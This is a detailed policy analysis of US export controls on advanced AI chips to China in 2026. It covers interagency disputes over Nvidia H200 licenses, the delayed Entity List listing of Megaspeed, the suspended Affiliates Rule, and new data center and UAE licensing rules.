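Teter favored the second interpretation. In one exchange that Semafor saw, he scolded officials drafting the restrictions for failing to carry out the president's agenda. A reasonable argument supports his complaint. The departments work for the president, who had heard the security objections to the H200 and approved it anyway. If State could attach conditions that no Chinese company would accept, it could reverse his decision without recommending a denial or defending one on appeal. Leaving the conditions undecided had some of the same effect, because customers would not order while they waited.

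But Trump had approved sales to "approved customers", so someone still had to decide who qualified. The January rule expressly left each license decision to BIS and the reviewing agencies. State was also among the departments with the clearest claim to a say on advanced chips. McGuire told the Financial Times that if State was raising national security concerns, the licenses carried real risks.

The disputed conditions give some support to this second view. The January rule requires a list of intended cloud customers from eight countries and territories, so asking Nvidia to identify such customers before shipping went little further than published policy. But it was not clear which conditions came from State, and its other demands may have been less reasonable.

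The timing is harder to defend. For applications that Commerce had sent to the agencies by December 18, their 30 days to respond ended by January 17, unless something paused the deadline. State had to object formally by then or be treated as having no objection. Executive Order 12981 does not let an agency simply keep negotiating.

Unless State filed a formal objection or questions to Nvidia paused the deadline, Commerce could have issued the licenses in January and so shares responsibility for the hold. It may have waited because it preferred an agreement with State to an open dispute over the president's policy. On the available evidence, State seems more likely to have been bargaining over conditions than trying to overturn the approval, particularly since BIS granted large licenses within a few months.

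### What BIS approved

BIS had approved 879,868 chips on 21 applications by May 11, 2026, according to an Associated Press report on figures the House Foreign Affairs Committee released in November. The chips include Nvidia's H200 and AMD's comparable MI325X. The two companies had requested more than 3.4 million chips on those applications, so BIS approved about 26%.

The date of the first license is uncertain. The committee's figures cover December 2025 to May 2026, and State was still seeking tighter conditions in early February, which suggests most of the approvals came in the spring.

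The cuts were uneven. Tencent received permission for all 150,000 chips it wanted, Baidu for 43,000 and BYD for 4,000, but Alibaba got only 75,000 of the roughly 950,000 it wanted, according to Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants*. In May 2026, Reuters' *US clears Nvidia H200 chip sales to 10 China firms* reported that around ten companies, also including ByteDance and JD.com, could each buy up to 75,000 H200s, either from Nvidia or through distributors such as Lenovo and Foxconn. Tencent's figure is twice that limit. It included subsidiaries and may have included AMD chips, and either could explain the difference.

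A limit of 75,000 chips per customer suggests that officials did more than check paperwork. The low overall approval rate is weaker evidence of a strict review, because Nvidia and AMD may have applied to export more chips than they expected to sell.

The four companies with published figures account for 272,000 chips, or 31% of the total, and all four are now on the Pentagon's list of companies with alleged military ties. Only Tencent, listed since January 2025, was on it throughout the review. The Pentagon added Alibaba, Baidu and BYD in February 2026, withdrew the additions, and restored them in June, after BIS had approved the three companies' purchases. The Pentagon may have accepted the sale to Tencent, objected and lost, or decided not to appeal.

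Press accounts of the committee's figures do not include the agencies' recommendations. According to Freedom Bunker, BIS said that State, Defense, Energy and Commerce all sign off on the final license conditions. That assurance is important if it holds for each H200 license, but a department that opposes a sale may still agree to the conditions because it expects the sale to be approved anyway and wants to improve the terms.

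In July a unit of the telecommunications company ZTE and two other Chinese firms were among the latest to receive permission to buy Nvidia and AMD chips, according to The Standard's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*. BIS says it has also rejected some applications.

### Which delays came from Beijing

An American license lets Nvidia ship a chip to China, but Chinese customs can still block the shipment. The table shows each government's position at four points in 2026.

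| Time | United States | China | H200 deliveries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early February | State wanted tighter conditions | Had approved a first batch, with the terms unsettled | None |
| Mid-May | BIS had approved about ten buyers | Was advising companies to hold back | None |
| July | BIS was approving more buyers | Had begun to allow some imports | "Very few", according to Kessler |
| November | Earlier approvals still stood | Was keeping about 600,000 chips waiting in Hong Kong | Several companies had about 10,000 each |

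China began resisting H200 imports before any American license could have taken effect. In December 2025, Chinese officials asked Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent how many H200s they needed, and considered making companies buy Chinese chips with them. Shortly after the American approval, the authorities reportedly told customs officers to stop H200 imports and told companies not to buy the chip unless necessary, according to Asianet Newsable's *Watch NVDA Stock Closely*. Some companies heard that they would get permission only in special circumstances, such as university research.

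At the end of January the Chinese government relented somewhat and approved several hundred thousand chips, with the first shipments for three internet companies. State's hold probably mattered most at this point, because Beijing was willing to admit some chips and Washington had not finished its review. Even then, the Chinese permits were restrictive, and customers were not using them to place orders. Nvidia may also have discouraged orders by demanding full payment in advance, with no cancellations or refunds.

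By May the main obstacle was in China. BIS had approved the buyers, but they had pulled back after guidance from Beijing. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had told a Senate hearing in April that the Chinese government was holding up purchases to keep investment in its own chip industry. Lutnick had an interest in blaming Beijing, but Reuters' sources agreed with him about the guidance. One of them said changes on the American side had partly triggered the guidance, but could not say what had changed.

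Nvidia's licensed sales to China did pick up, and it reported $2.4 billion for the quarter that ended on October 25. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* points out that this covers all licensed products of the H200's generation, not the H200 alone. The figure is hard to reconcile with the estimate of 600,000 chips in Hong Kong. If Nvidia had counted them all as sales that quarter, it would have earned only $4,000 for each, far below a plausible price. Either Nvidia had not yet counted most of them as revenue, or the estimate is too high.

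On November 17 Nvidia announced that it was no longer shipping these products to China, despite its approvals. It did not explain why. Beijing's import restrictions and growing criticism in Congress are possible reasons, but neither required Nvidia to stop.

### Kessler's reported pressure on BIS staff

Two days after that announcement, The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported that Kessler had pressed BIS staff in recent months to approve H200 sales faster. According to the summary in Stanciuc (2026), *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official*, three people with knowledge of the matter described the pressure, and two of them said Kessler had in some cases told staff to approve exports over other departments' objections.

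The under secretary accused of slowing thousands of other licenses by insisting on reviewing them himself had apparently sped up licensing for this product. This supports the suspicion that attention from BIS's leadership, as well as the number of licensing officers, determined which applications moved. Speeding up licensing may also be what an under secretary should do after the president has set a priority. Even with this pressure, licensing took more than half a year, according to Nvidia.

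Approving a sale over an objection does not by itself break the rules, because the Operating Committee's chair can do so, subject to appeal. Whether Kessler's reported instructions were proper depends on what happened to the objections. If a department made a formal objection and BIS issued the license without sending the case to the committee, BIS violated the executive order. If the case went to the committee and Kessler told the chair how to decide, the instruction may not have violated the order's wording, but it compromised the chair's neutrality. If the objections were informal or came after the deadline, BIS was free to disregard them. The published accounts do not show which of these happened.

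A department can appeal only if it knows about a decision in time. In The Straits Times' *Nvidia crisis spurs scrutiny of US agency that oversees chip curbs*, people familiar with BIS say that Kessler's management isolated BIS staff from their counterparts in other agencies. If so, State and Defense would have depended even more on the formal procedure, while BIS was under pressure to move cases through it quickly.

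In a general defense quoted by the Associated Press, BIS said its decisions follow the January rule and the "significant additional national security-related requirements" in it. BIS thus explained the standard it applied but did not address whether Kessler told staff to approve particular sales that other departments opposed.

### What review can still change

Since the president hears the final appeal, Trump's December announcement let the departments know, in effect, how he would rule on any objection to selling the chip at all. Only objections to a particular buyer, quantity or use still had a realistic chance of succeeding.

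Such objections can matter greatly. In the 1980s, no one was required to ask whether the White House's policy of trade with Iraq extended to the missile center Saad 16. In 2026, State could ask whether the president's approval of H200 sales extended to military use, and Commerce had not issued the disputed licenses while State was asking. Officials also approved far fewer chips than Nvidia and AMD had requested. Reviewing agencies could have challenged Tencent's purchase in the same way by citing the Pentagon's own list, a specific argument that the president had not publicly rejected.

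Political pressure makes it harder for officials to object. An official who objects to one sale may appear to be resisting the president's whole policy, especially when, on a conference call, the applicant's lawyer mentions a meeting with the president. The departments' leaders may also be unwilling to sign an appeal that would ultimately go to the president. So a lack of appeals would not show that the departments were satisfied with the licenses.

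The conditions also have to be enforced after the chips arrive. According to Meeks, Teter was not aware of Nvidia checking any of the H200s it had shipped to China. Reuters reported in November that a Chinese university with close ties to the military, which is on the Entity List, had bought H200s the month before. The January rule bars such a buyer from receiving the chips or using them remotely, but a laboratory test in the United States and a promise from the first purchaser cannot prevent a later resale.

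## Megaspeed, 2024 to 2026: how a company stayed off the Entity List

Megaspeed, a cloud computing company in Singapore, bought about $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia equipment and rented much of it to the Chinese company Alibaba, according to NextShark's *U.S. blacklists Megaspeed, the Nvidia chip buyer in the Huang scandal*. The Commerce Department began investigating in 2024 whether Megaspeed had diverted chips to China, but did not put the company on the Entity List until November 23, 2026. By then State, Defense and the Treasury had wanted it listed for months. A majority of the agencies on the responsible committee can vote to list a company, but a Commerce official must first circulate the proposal and BIS must then issue the listing for it to take effect, with no deadline for either step.

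### How a company gets on the list

The End-User Review Committee decides who goes on the Entity List. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744*, its members come from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and, "where appropriate", the Treasury. CustomsMobile's copy of the supplement, checked in August 2026, has the same text.

Any member agency can propose adding a company by submitting the proposal to the chair, a Commerce official, who is responsible for circulating it to the others. The committee must vote within 30 days after the chair circulates it, unless all members agree to postpone. Removing a company or changing its entry takes a unanimous vote, but adding one takes only a simple majority, so on paper no single agency can keep a company off the list.

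An agency that dislikes the result can appeal to the Advisory Committee and the Review Board, as in a license dispute, and finally to the president. Whenever the members fail to reach a majority by the deadline, the matter moves up a level. In license disputes, by contrast, a tie in the Advisory Committee leaves the earlier decision standing. If the timetable for license appeals applies unchanged, a disputed proposal reaches the president at most 67 days after the chair circulates it: 30 days for the first vote, 11 for each of the two later votes, and 5 for each of the three appeals.

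The committee's final decision counts as clearance from every member agency to publish the listing, even those that voted against it. The chair passes the decision to BIS, which drafts the change to the regulations and does not have to give notice or invite comments first. The committee can also inform a party individually with an "is informed" letter, like the one that restricted Nvidia's H20, but the chair prepares that letter and another Commerce official signs it.

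### The record from 2024 to November 2026

The Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026) summarizes the joint timeline of the investigation that Commerce and the Justice Department published in mid-November 2026. Most of what is known about events inside the administration comes from anonymous accounts, mainly in Caputo and Curi's *Lutnick stalled curbing Nvidia chip sales to China* (2026), written for Axios, and IBTimes UK's *Scott Bessent Reportedly Presses Lutnick Over Nvidia Customer as Trump Officials Clash*.

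| Date | Event | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Commerce opens an investigation after noticing suspicious activity | Joint statement |
| May 2025 | Commerce asks Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed | Joint statement |
| June 2025 | Nvidia puts Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. BIS agents and Singaporean police inspect the company and interview its chief executive | Joint statement |
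| After the June 2025 visit | Justice takes the lead in a criminal investigation | Joint statement |
| Autumn 2025 | White House and intelligence officials start pressing Commerce to act | Anonymous officials |
| May 2026 | Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick receives a memorandum on Megaspeed. President Trump approves action on chip diversion | Anonymous officials |
| August 2026 | Trump approves action again | Anonymous officials |
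| November 5, 2026 | Trump approves action a third time | Anonymous officials |
| November 23, 2026 | BIS lists Megaspeed and six other companies | Published rule |

Members of Congress had also warned Commerce. In October 2025, Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, asked Lutnick to investigate Megaspeed, according to Freedom Bunker's *Megablacklisted* (2026). Cotton called Megaspeed a spin-off of 7Road, a cloud company owned by the Chinese government, and said it had recently received billions of dollars' worth of American chips.

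In October 2025, the New York Times reported that the US Commerce Department was investigating whether Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that had bought about $2 billion of Nvidia's chips, was helping Chinese companies get around American export controls. Singapore's police said they were also investigating the company. Megaspeed said it complied with the law, and Nvidia said it had found no evidence that chips had been diverted.

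While the government considered listing Megaspeed, any American supplier could sell it advanced chips without a license, provided the company counted as Singaporean rather than Chinese. This did not change until the data center rule of November 2026. Nvidia's "no sell" decision applied only to its own sales, and Nvidia could have reversed it without asking anyone.

It is also unclear how well that policy worked. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official who opposed the H200 sales, says Megaspeed kept buying chips after Nvidia's decision. *Commerce Praises Lutnick While Dodging the Biggest Question in the Nvidia Scandal* (2026), from the conservative site RedState, reports that McGuire has asked whether the decision covered two related companies, Speedmatrix and PT Megaspeed International. The joint statement did not address this. The delay did less harm if Nvidia's ban was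 complete, but if McGuire is right about the purchases, a listing in mid-2025 that named the related companies could have blocked them.

### What President Trump approved

According to Caputo and Curi, Lutnick met several colleagues in the White House Situation Room on November 5, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Trade Representative Jamieson Greer, and Marco Rubio, the secretary of state and national security adviser. Bessent asked why Commerce had resisted new controls, particularly on Megaspeed, and the others sided with him. Lutnick said he needed to check with the president, so the group went to the Oval Office that afternoon. Lutnick warned Trump that the measures would start a trade war with China, but Trump told them to go ahead. Outside the room, Lutnick reportedly offered to "develop some options and come back".

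Commerce spokesperson Kristen Eichamer denied that Bessent had confronted Lutnick, saying they "had no such conversation", but did not immediately comment on the other allegations. Bessent declined to discuss the meeting, according to the Associated Press' *Bessent Blames Lutnick's Commerce Department For Not Restricting Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026). The White House said Trump had complete confidence in Lutnick.

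Axios interviewed six people who had heard the discussions or been briefed on them. It names none of them, and those it quotes criticize Lutnick, but Bessent's public remarks confirm that the departments disagreed.

The reported approvals in May and August are harder to interpret. Caputo and Curi write that Trump approved "taking action" against suspected diversion, which could mean listing Megaspeed, a wider rule on chips, or both. One official told them that Lutnick had met Trump privately to try to change Trump's mind about the export limits. If Lutnick succeeded, the inaction that followed was Trump's policy as well as Lutnick's.

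Bessent's account of the president's wishes should also be read with some caution. In Hindustan Times' *Scott Bessent blames Howard Lutnick's Commerce Department for delay*, Bessent says Trump made it very clear that China should not receive any Nvidia chips better than the A100, an older processor. But Trump had publicly approved sales of the much more powerful H200 eleven months earlier.

The November approval is better evidence that Lutnick was acting against instructions, though only briefly. Several cabinet members reportedly heard Trump's decision, and BIS listed Megaspeed 18 days later, after the press had reported the delay and Bessent had criticized it on television.

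### How one department could hold off a majority

On November 13, Bessent told CNBC that the Treasury, the Pentagon, State and the trade representative had favored listing Megaspeed for months. "But Commerce has the pen," he said (The Straits Times' *Bessent blames US Commerce Dept over lack of export controls*). Senator Pete Ricketts, a Republican who had pressed for the listing, also said that State, the Treasury and the Pentagon had supported it (Townhall's *Megaspeed Finally Put on Commerce Blacklist* (2026)).

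Four agencies favored listing Megaspeed and one opposed it, but the trade representative, one of the four, has no seat on the End-User Review Committee. If the Treasury took part, State, Defense and the Treasury would have had three of five votes, enough to list the company. If it did not, State and Defense would have had two of four and would have needed Energy, whose position is not public. The regulation does not specify who decides when the Treasury's participation is "appropriate".

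A tie at each level would have been enough to send the case up to the next, and eventually to the president. The Treasury has no vote on the two higher bodies, so State and Defense could have tied the vote there too if Energy sided with Commerce. If Trump supported the listing, as Axios reports, Commerce could not have won through the formal procedure.

But the procedure, including its 30-day limit, starts only when the chair circulates a proposal. An agency can appeal only if it is "not satisfied with the outcome of the vote", so if the chair has not circulated its proposal, it has no vote to appeal and no missed deadline to cite. It can complain to more senior officials, as Bessent and Rubio did, but an agreement in the Situation Room does not count as a committee vote.

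BIS can also leave a listing unpublished after the committee has approved it. A final decision clears BIS to publish, but the regulation sets no deadline. The other agencies have already won the vote, so they have nothing to appeal.

These two gaps explain Bessent's remark. Commerce has one vote, like every other member of the committee, but it also does the committee's clerical work, and the rules assume that it will do so promptly. If its officials can leave a proposal unprocessed, Commerce becomes in practice what Tsebelis calls a veto player, even though the voting rules don't make it one.

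When officials raised warnings about Megaspeed at deputy-level meetings, Undersecretary Jeffrey Kessler told them, "That's a decision for the secretary," according to IBTimes UK. The regulation doesn't give that decision to the secretary of commerce, who has a vote only if a dispute reaches the Review Board. But the secretary is in charge of both the official who circulates proposals and the bureau that publishes listings.

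### Whether the committee ever voted

Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) notes that, according to the published rule, the committee decided to add the seven companies. The committee must therefore have decided by November 23. The published accounts don't give the date of a vote or how each agency voted, and none mentions an earlier vote on Megaspeed.

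There are at least three possible explanations for the months before that. The other departments may have pressed Lutnick in meetings without ever sending the chair a formal proposal. If so, they share some responsibility, because a proposal would at least have obliged the chair to circulate it. They may instead have sent a proposal that the chair did not circulate. Or the committee may have approved a listing that BIS did not publish.

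IBTimes UK mentions "proposals from other US agencies" to restrict Megaspeed. This is slight evidence against the idea that nobody proposed anything, although "proposals" may not mean formal submissions. HeadTopics' *Bessent Blames Lutnick Over Stalled Megaspeed Export Crackdown* states that an order to restrict Megaspeed circulated inside Commerce and that Lutnick never signed it, but HeadTopics is a news aggregator and does not identify its source. If the report is right, the order could have been a draft Entity List entry or a different kind of restriction.

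The government could easily settle this by releasing the dates when an agency first proposed listing Megaspeed, when the chair circulated the proposal, and when the committee voted. None of these dates would reveal intelligence about the company.

### More than 100 other companies

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also left companies other than Megaspeed off the Entity List. Its *Additions to the Entity List* (2025), published on October 9, 2025, added 26 companies and three addresses, mostly in China and Turkey. BIS then added no more for over 13 months, a gap the New York Times called the longest in 18 years. It had added 463 entries in 2022 and 465 in 2023, about nine a week, according to Elizabeth Warren's July 2026 letter, released by the Senate Banking Committee.

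Reuters reported in June 2026 that the government was holding back listings for more than 100 companies, including the AI company DeepSeek and the memory chipmaker CXMT, to avoid raising tensions with Beijing. According to the report, which the Miami Herald carried as *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek, more than 100 firms*, an interagency committee had approved DeepSeek, CXMT and others for the list in 2025, but BIS did not publish the decision.

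It is less certain how many of the companies had committee approval. The Next Web's *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* interprets the report as saying that all of them did. Reuters links the approval only to DeepSeek, CXMT and unspecified "other companies", and describes the larger group as flagged risks awaiting publication. It is also unclear whether Megaspeed was among them.

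The delay may have done serious harm. Malay Mail (2026) reports that one anonymous source told Reuters that companies the government had flagged but not listed supplied Russian drones recovered in Poland. This is weak evidence, and a listing would have mattered only if the companies supplied American goods after the committee had approved their listing.

A shortage of staff probably does not explain the pause. In November 2025, a month after the last additions, BIS removed Arrow China Electronics Trade from the list, along with six aliases it had attached to another company's entry. *U.S. Department Of Commerce Officially Suspends Enforcement Of The Affiliates Rule* (2025), by Arnold & Porter, the law firm that represented Arrow, describes the change. Removals need a unanimous vote, so the committee could evidently still agree, and BIS could still publish changes to the list. The removals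 do not show that the committee kept meeting in 2026, which is why Warren asked Commerce whether it did.

The wider pause also looks more like administration policy than Lutnick's personal choice. Reuters attributed it to the administration's concern about relations with Beijing, and Warren cited a report that the administration had blocked BIS from adding the companies. If so, Lutnick and Kessler could reasonably have believed that any new China-related listing needed political approval, regardless of what the committee had decided. In that case, the other departments were asking for an exception for Megaspeed, and the dispute was over who could grant it.

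### The Affiliates Rule

While BIS was adding no companies to the Entity List, it had also suspended a rule that would have automatically extended existing listings to many subsidiaries. Before that rule, a listing did not cover a subsidiary that was a separate legal entity, so a listed company could buy through a subsidiary until BIS listed the subsidiary too. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) published the Affiliates Rule on September 30, 2025. The rule extends the restrictions to any foreign company at least 50% owned by listed parties, directly or through other companies.

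The rule adds together the stakes of different listed parties, so it covers a company if one owns 30% and another owns 20%, as The National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* explains. It counts ownership, not control, so a listed party that appoints most of a company's board but owns 49% of its shares does not bring the company under the rule.

Six weeks later, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) suspended the rule for a year, until November 9, 2026, as part of a truce in which Beijing suspended its own restrictions on exports of rare earths, the metals used in magnets and electronics. According to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026), BIS extended the suspension on November 5, the day of the reported Oval Office meeting about Megaspeed. The suspension now runs through January 10, 2027, the current end date of the truce. As of early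 December the rule remains suspended, and it will take effect again after January 10 unless BIS grants another extension.

With the Affiliates Rule suspended, BIS has to name each subsidiary separately, and each listing takes a committee decision and a publication. The pause in listings therefore did more damage than it would have done with the rule in force. For example, BIS had to list Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, by name, but the rule would have covered any foreign company at least half owned by Megaspeed.

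### Reasons for waiting

Lutnick has not publicly explained the delay. Press accounts attribute it mainly to concerns about trade. China had used its rare earths to get the Affiliates Rule suspended, so Lutnick's warning of a trade war had some basis. But the Treasury and the trade representative, who are at least as responsible for trade relations with China as Commerce is, wanted Megaspeed listed, and Bessent himself had announced the suspension of the Affiliates Rule. Their support weakens the argument that the listing would have ended the truce, although they might have misjudged Beijing.

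The criminal investigation could have been another reason. Prosecutors sometimes want other agencies to hold back to avoid alerting a suspect or complicating the evidence. The New York Times reported that Justice asked Commerce to pause its investigation after Nvidia's top lawyer contacted Commerce officials. A person familiar with the bureau's investigation told the Associated Press that Nvidia had not intervened.

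However, a request to pause an investigation is not a request to delay a listing. Megaspeed had known of the government's interest since at least June 2025, when agents visited the company and interviewed its chief executive, so a listing would hardly have revealed the investigation. The joint statement does not mention the Entity List or say that Justice opposed a listing. BIS eventually listed Megaspeed while the criminal investigation was still open and before the company had been charged.

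Commerce might also have wanted better evidence. Megaspeed says it is a "compliant and legal company". In December 2025 it said that reviews involving BIS, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia had found no evidence of illicit chip transfers, though none of the three has publicly confirmed this. On November 10, 2026, Malaysia's trade minister said the ministry had received no evidence that Speedmatrix had broken Malaysian law, but a sale can violate American export rules without violating Malaysian law.

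A listing does not require proof of diversion. The November rule cites a "significant risk" that the seven companies are, or will become, involved in diverting advanced chips, without stating that any of them has done so. If Commerce was waiting for proof, it was applying a stricter standard than the regulations require.

There is still some case for caution, because a company can lose its suppliers on suspicion and then find it hard to get off the list. The seven companies include Apex Enterprise Solutions, which Bloomberg identified as a unit of Alibaba. Alibaba called the listing "erroneous" and said that Apex had never diverted restricted chips and that it would pursue all legal avenues. Apex can ask the committee to remove it, but if even one agency disagrees, it stays on the list unless an appeal overturns the result. Apex cannot use the ordinary BIS appeals process.

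RedState reports that Singaporean authorities asked for American help in tracing shipments of servers, and that two sources described the cooperation as limited. If that is accurate, the US government was waiting for proof while doing little to help the investigators best placed to find it.

### What the listing changed

Exporters now need a license to send any of the seven companies anything covered by the Export Administration Regulations, and BIS reviews applications with a presumption of denial. Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* notes that the rule took effect when the government released it for public inspection, two days before publication. BIS can therefore put a listing into effect almost immediately after deciding to issue it.

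McGuire argues that this listing will make almost no difference to Megaspeed's access to Nvidia's AI chips. BIS did not give any of the seven companies a "Footnote 4" designation, which extends a listing to many foreign-made goods produced with American technology. BIS had previously given that designation to Chinese companies that it listed over their access to advanced AI chips. TSMC makes most of Nvidia's chips in Taiwan, so McGuire reasons that a listing without Footnote 4 does not cover them. McGuire suggests that BIS either overlooked the designation or deliberately kept the restrictions narrow.

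Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* disagrees about the most advanced chips. A separate rule, which BIS kept in its November changes, already makes these chips subject to American export regulations wherever they are made. The listing covers everything subject to the regulations, so on this reading it covers Nvidia's advanced chips even without Footnote 4. Megaspeed might still be able to buy less powerful AI processors, networking chips and other data center hardware made abroad.

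Tom's Hardware has the better argument on advanced chips, unless the separate rule has an exception that neither side mentions. McGuire is right about the less powerful equipment, and leaving it out is a real gap because a data center needs a lot of it.

McGuire's broader doubt about how much the listing adds is harder to dismiss. The November data center rule, which took effect four days before the listing, already required a license to send advanced chips to these companies. For these chips, the listing mainly added the presumption that officials will deny an application. A listing a year earlier would have created the license requirement itself.

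The requirement also applies only to new exports, re-exports and transfers, so it does not take away the chips Megaspeed already has. The most immediate threat to the company's existing computers may come from Malaysia, whose trade ministry said it would advise data center operators not to provide space, infrastructure or services to the seven companies. Two weeks earlier, the ministry had said it was not investigating Speedmatrix.

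## Rules and bills for licensing advanced chips, tested against the cases

Megaspeed could keep buying chips while officials argued over whether to list it, because sales to a Singaporean company needed no license. BIS has since extended the license requirement to Singapore and dropped it for selected buyers in the United Arab Emirates. Members of Congress want to change who decides on applications and how much BIS has to disclose about those it leaves undecided. Any bill Congress has not passed by the end of its term on January 3, 2027, will lapse.

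### Requiring licenses for more sales

The November 2026 rule requires licenses for chips going to Singapore, Malaysia and three other countries, and to data centers anywhere that supply more than a set amount of computing power to Chinese companies. If it had been in force in 2024, Megaspeed would probably have needed licenses on both grounds. State and Defense could then have objected to particular sales without waiting for a Commerce official to circulate a listing proposal, and the chips would not have shipped while the agencies disagreed. The rule would have affected that case more than any change to the voting rules.

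The rule also covers changes in use after delivery, which the 1998 controls on supercomputers could not easily keep up with. According to Morrison Foerster, a data center operator that starts serving Chinese companies above the threshold needs a license even if it had no part in importing the chips. Exporters must ask about the data center's customers. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that if the data center cannot or will not answer, BIS will presume that the exporter knew of a prohibited use. Serving a Chinese company indirectly also counts, for example when a customer outside China trains a model for one.

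BIS may not have the legal authority for all of this. It had previously advised that providing computing power was not subject to its regulations, because the provider sends the customer no goods, software or technology. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had also supported a bill, H.R. 2683, to give it authority over remote access. The bill would require foreign companies to have a license for remote access to controlled items, according to Bloomberg Government's *BGOV Bill Analysis* (2026), but it has not become law. BIS may have supported it only to remove doubt about its authority. Still, the rule's legal basis is stronger for restricting shipments of chips than for restricting what an operator does with chips it already has.

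More surprisingly, BIS now maintains that an older rule already required a license for chips exported "for" a Chinese company, including chips for a data center if the company would use more than half of its computing power from abroad. On that reading, if Alibaba used that much of any Megaspeed data center, Megaspeed's suppliers needed licenses all along, and Commerce could have acted against the sales without listing anyone. But in May 2025 BIS had described supplying chips to data centers that train models for Chinese companies only as a "red flag" for possible weapons or military-intelligence uses, as Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* recounts. That would be an odd warning to give about sales that already needed a license. Morrison Foerster call the claims about past data center deals "contestable", which seems right.

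Chinese AI companies tried to book capacity in foreign data centers ahead of the rule, according to a Reuters report cited in The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026). They had similarly stocked up on H20 chips before the April 2025 restriction. The US can't control chips already in Chinese warehouses, but it still has leverage over the rentals because the data centers will want more American chips.

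Data centers that already serve such companies have 90 days to obtain a license, and BIS has 90 days to decide an application. A data center that applied on the first day could reach both deadlines at once, with no margin for pauses in the review. WilmerHale also notes that the rule does not identify which prohibition these licenses would lift. Operators therefore do not know exactly what they risk if they keep serving a customer after the deadline while BIS considers the application.

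The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, which WilmerHale take as a sign of a split within the government. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." The Treasury and the Council got around Commerce's reluctance by writing the rule themselves, but BIS, which is part of Commerce, will handle the licence applications. BIS could weaken the rule only by approving many applications, and other agencies can dispute those approvals. If BIS does nothing, the restriction on new shipments stays in place.

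### How much work the rule adds

For comparison, the Bureau of Industry and Security expected about 100 more license applications a year from the H200 policy of January 2026, about 50 fewer from the Emirates' new status, and 245 fewer from suspending the Affiliates Rule for a year.

The five countries would add 250 applications a year if each added as many as the Emirates' new status removes, and the data center control would add 100 if it added as many as the H200 policy. The total of 350 is about 1% of the 30,500 applications BIS processed in 2025. At the recent rate of about 175 applications per employee, two more people could handle them.

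This rough guess is probably too low. The Emirates figure includes goods other than chips, but the Emirates change freed only selected buyers, and Singapore and Malaysia have large data center industries. The threshold is also low, at about 750 H200 chips, according to a TechCrunch calculation in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*. The rule also tightens requirements for factories that make advanced chips for foreign designers. Holland & Knight expects this to immediately disrupt designers in Israel, for example, unless BIS has already approved them.

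How often agencies will disagree about applications matters more than the number of applications. The Operating Committee reviewed 614 cases in fiscal 2023. If agencies dispute half of the 350 new applications, the committee will have 175 more cases, an increase of more than a quarter. Disputes over an earlier set of chip rules had already overwhelmed it by January 2024.

### Approving buyers in advance

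BIS took the opposite approach in the Emirates. American officials at first negotiated licenses for chips going there under the 2025 agreement on AI cooperation. Since July 10, 2026, some buyers have not needed a license. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) lists them: Emirati government agencies, including the armed forces; two Emirati AI companies, G42 and Core42; and eight American companies, such as Microsoft and OpenAI, with their subsidiaries. Other buyers still need a license, but one of them, the Emirati company MGX, can expect a favorable review, according to Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A*.

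The case for this is that officials can judge a buyer's security once instead of for every shipment. A separate review of each server that Microsoft sends to its own data center in Abu Dhabi probably adds little. The change saves BIS very little work, though, since 50 applications are less than 0.2% of its total. The buyers gain much more because they no longer have to wait in BIS's queue.

The drawback is that other agencies have nothing to dispute. When the government stopped requiring licenses for many supercomputers in 1996, it lost the chance to notice that a buyer was a weapons laboratory. The Emirates' list at least names the buyers, so officials would make a comparable mistake only if they misjudged a company they had examined. But other agencies still cannot object to a particular order. State gained influence over the H200 sales by asking how many chips each buyer would get and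 on what terms, whereas the rule sets no limit on quantity for an approved Emirati buyer.

Fewer departments have a say in choosing the approved buyers, too. The secretary of commerce decides within 30 days of a request, in consultation with the secretary of state and the national security adviser. Defense and Energy have no stated role and no right to appeal. For private Emirati companies, the National Law Review's *BIS Eases US Export Controls for UAE* calls the procedure "undefined". BIS will consider American interests and the company's record of compliance, criteria broad enough to allow almost any decision. If the secretary misses the deadline, the company stays off the list and still needs licenses.

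Two limits narrow the arrangement. Approval does not override controls based on how a buyer uses the goods, including the November rule on data centers, so G42 would need a license to supply a Chinese company above the threshold. The approvals of G42 and Core42 also expire on April 6, 2027 unless BIS gives notice otherwise. BIS expects the two to become American companies by then or to apply again. If officials cannot agree on what to do, the license requirement returns, much as the Dutch control did in 2019 when ASML's license ran out.

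### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule would have required a license for advanced chips everywhere, with exceptions to keep the number of licenses manageable. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* describes its terms. Eighteen close allies and partners could buy without a license. Officials would presume approval for many other countries up to a national cap, and presume denial for more sensitive countries. A buyer could also receive up to 26.9 million units of processing performance a year, roughly 1,700 H200 chips, without a license. Large cloud companies could get a single approval to build data centers in many countries if they kept at least 75% of their controlled chips in the United States and allied countries.

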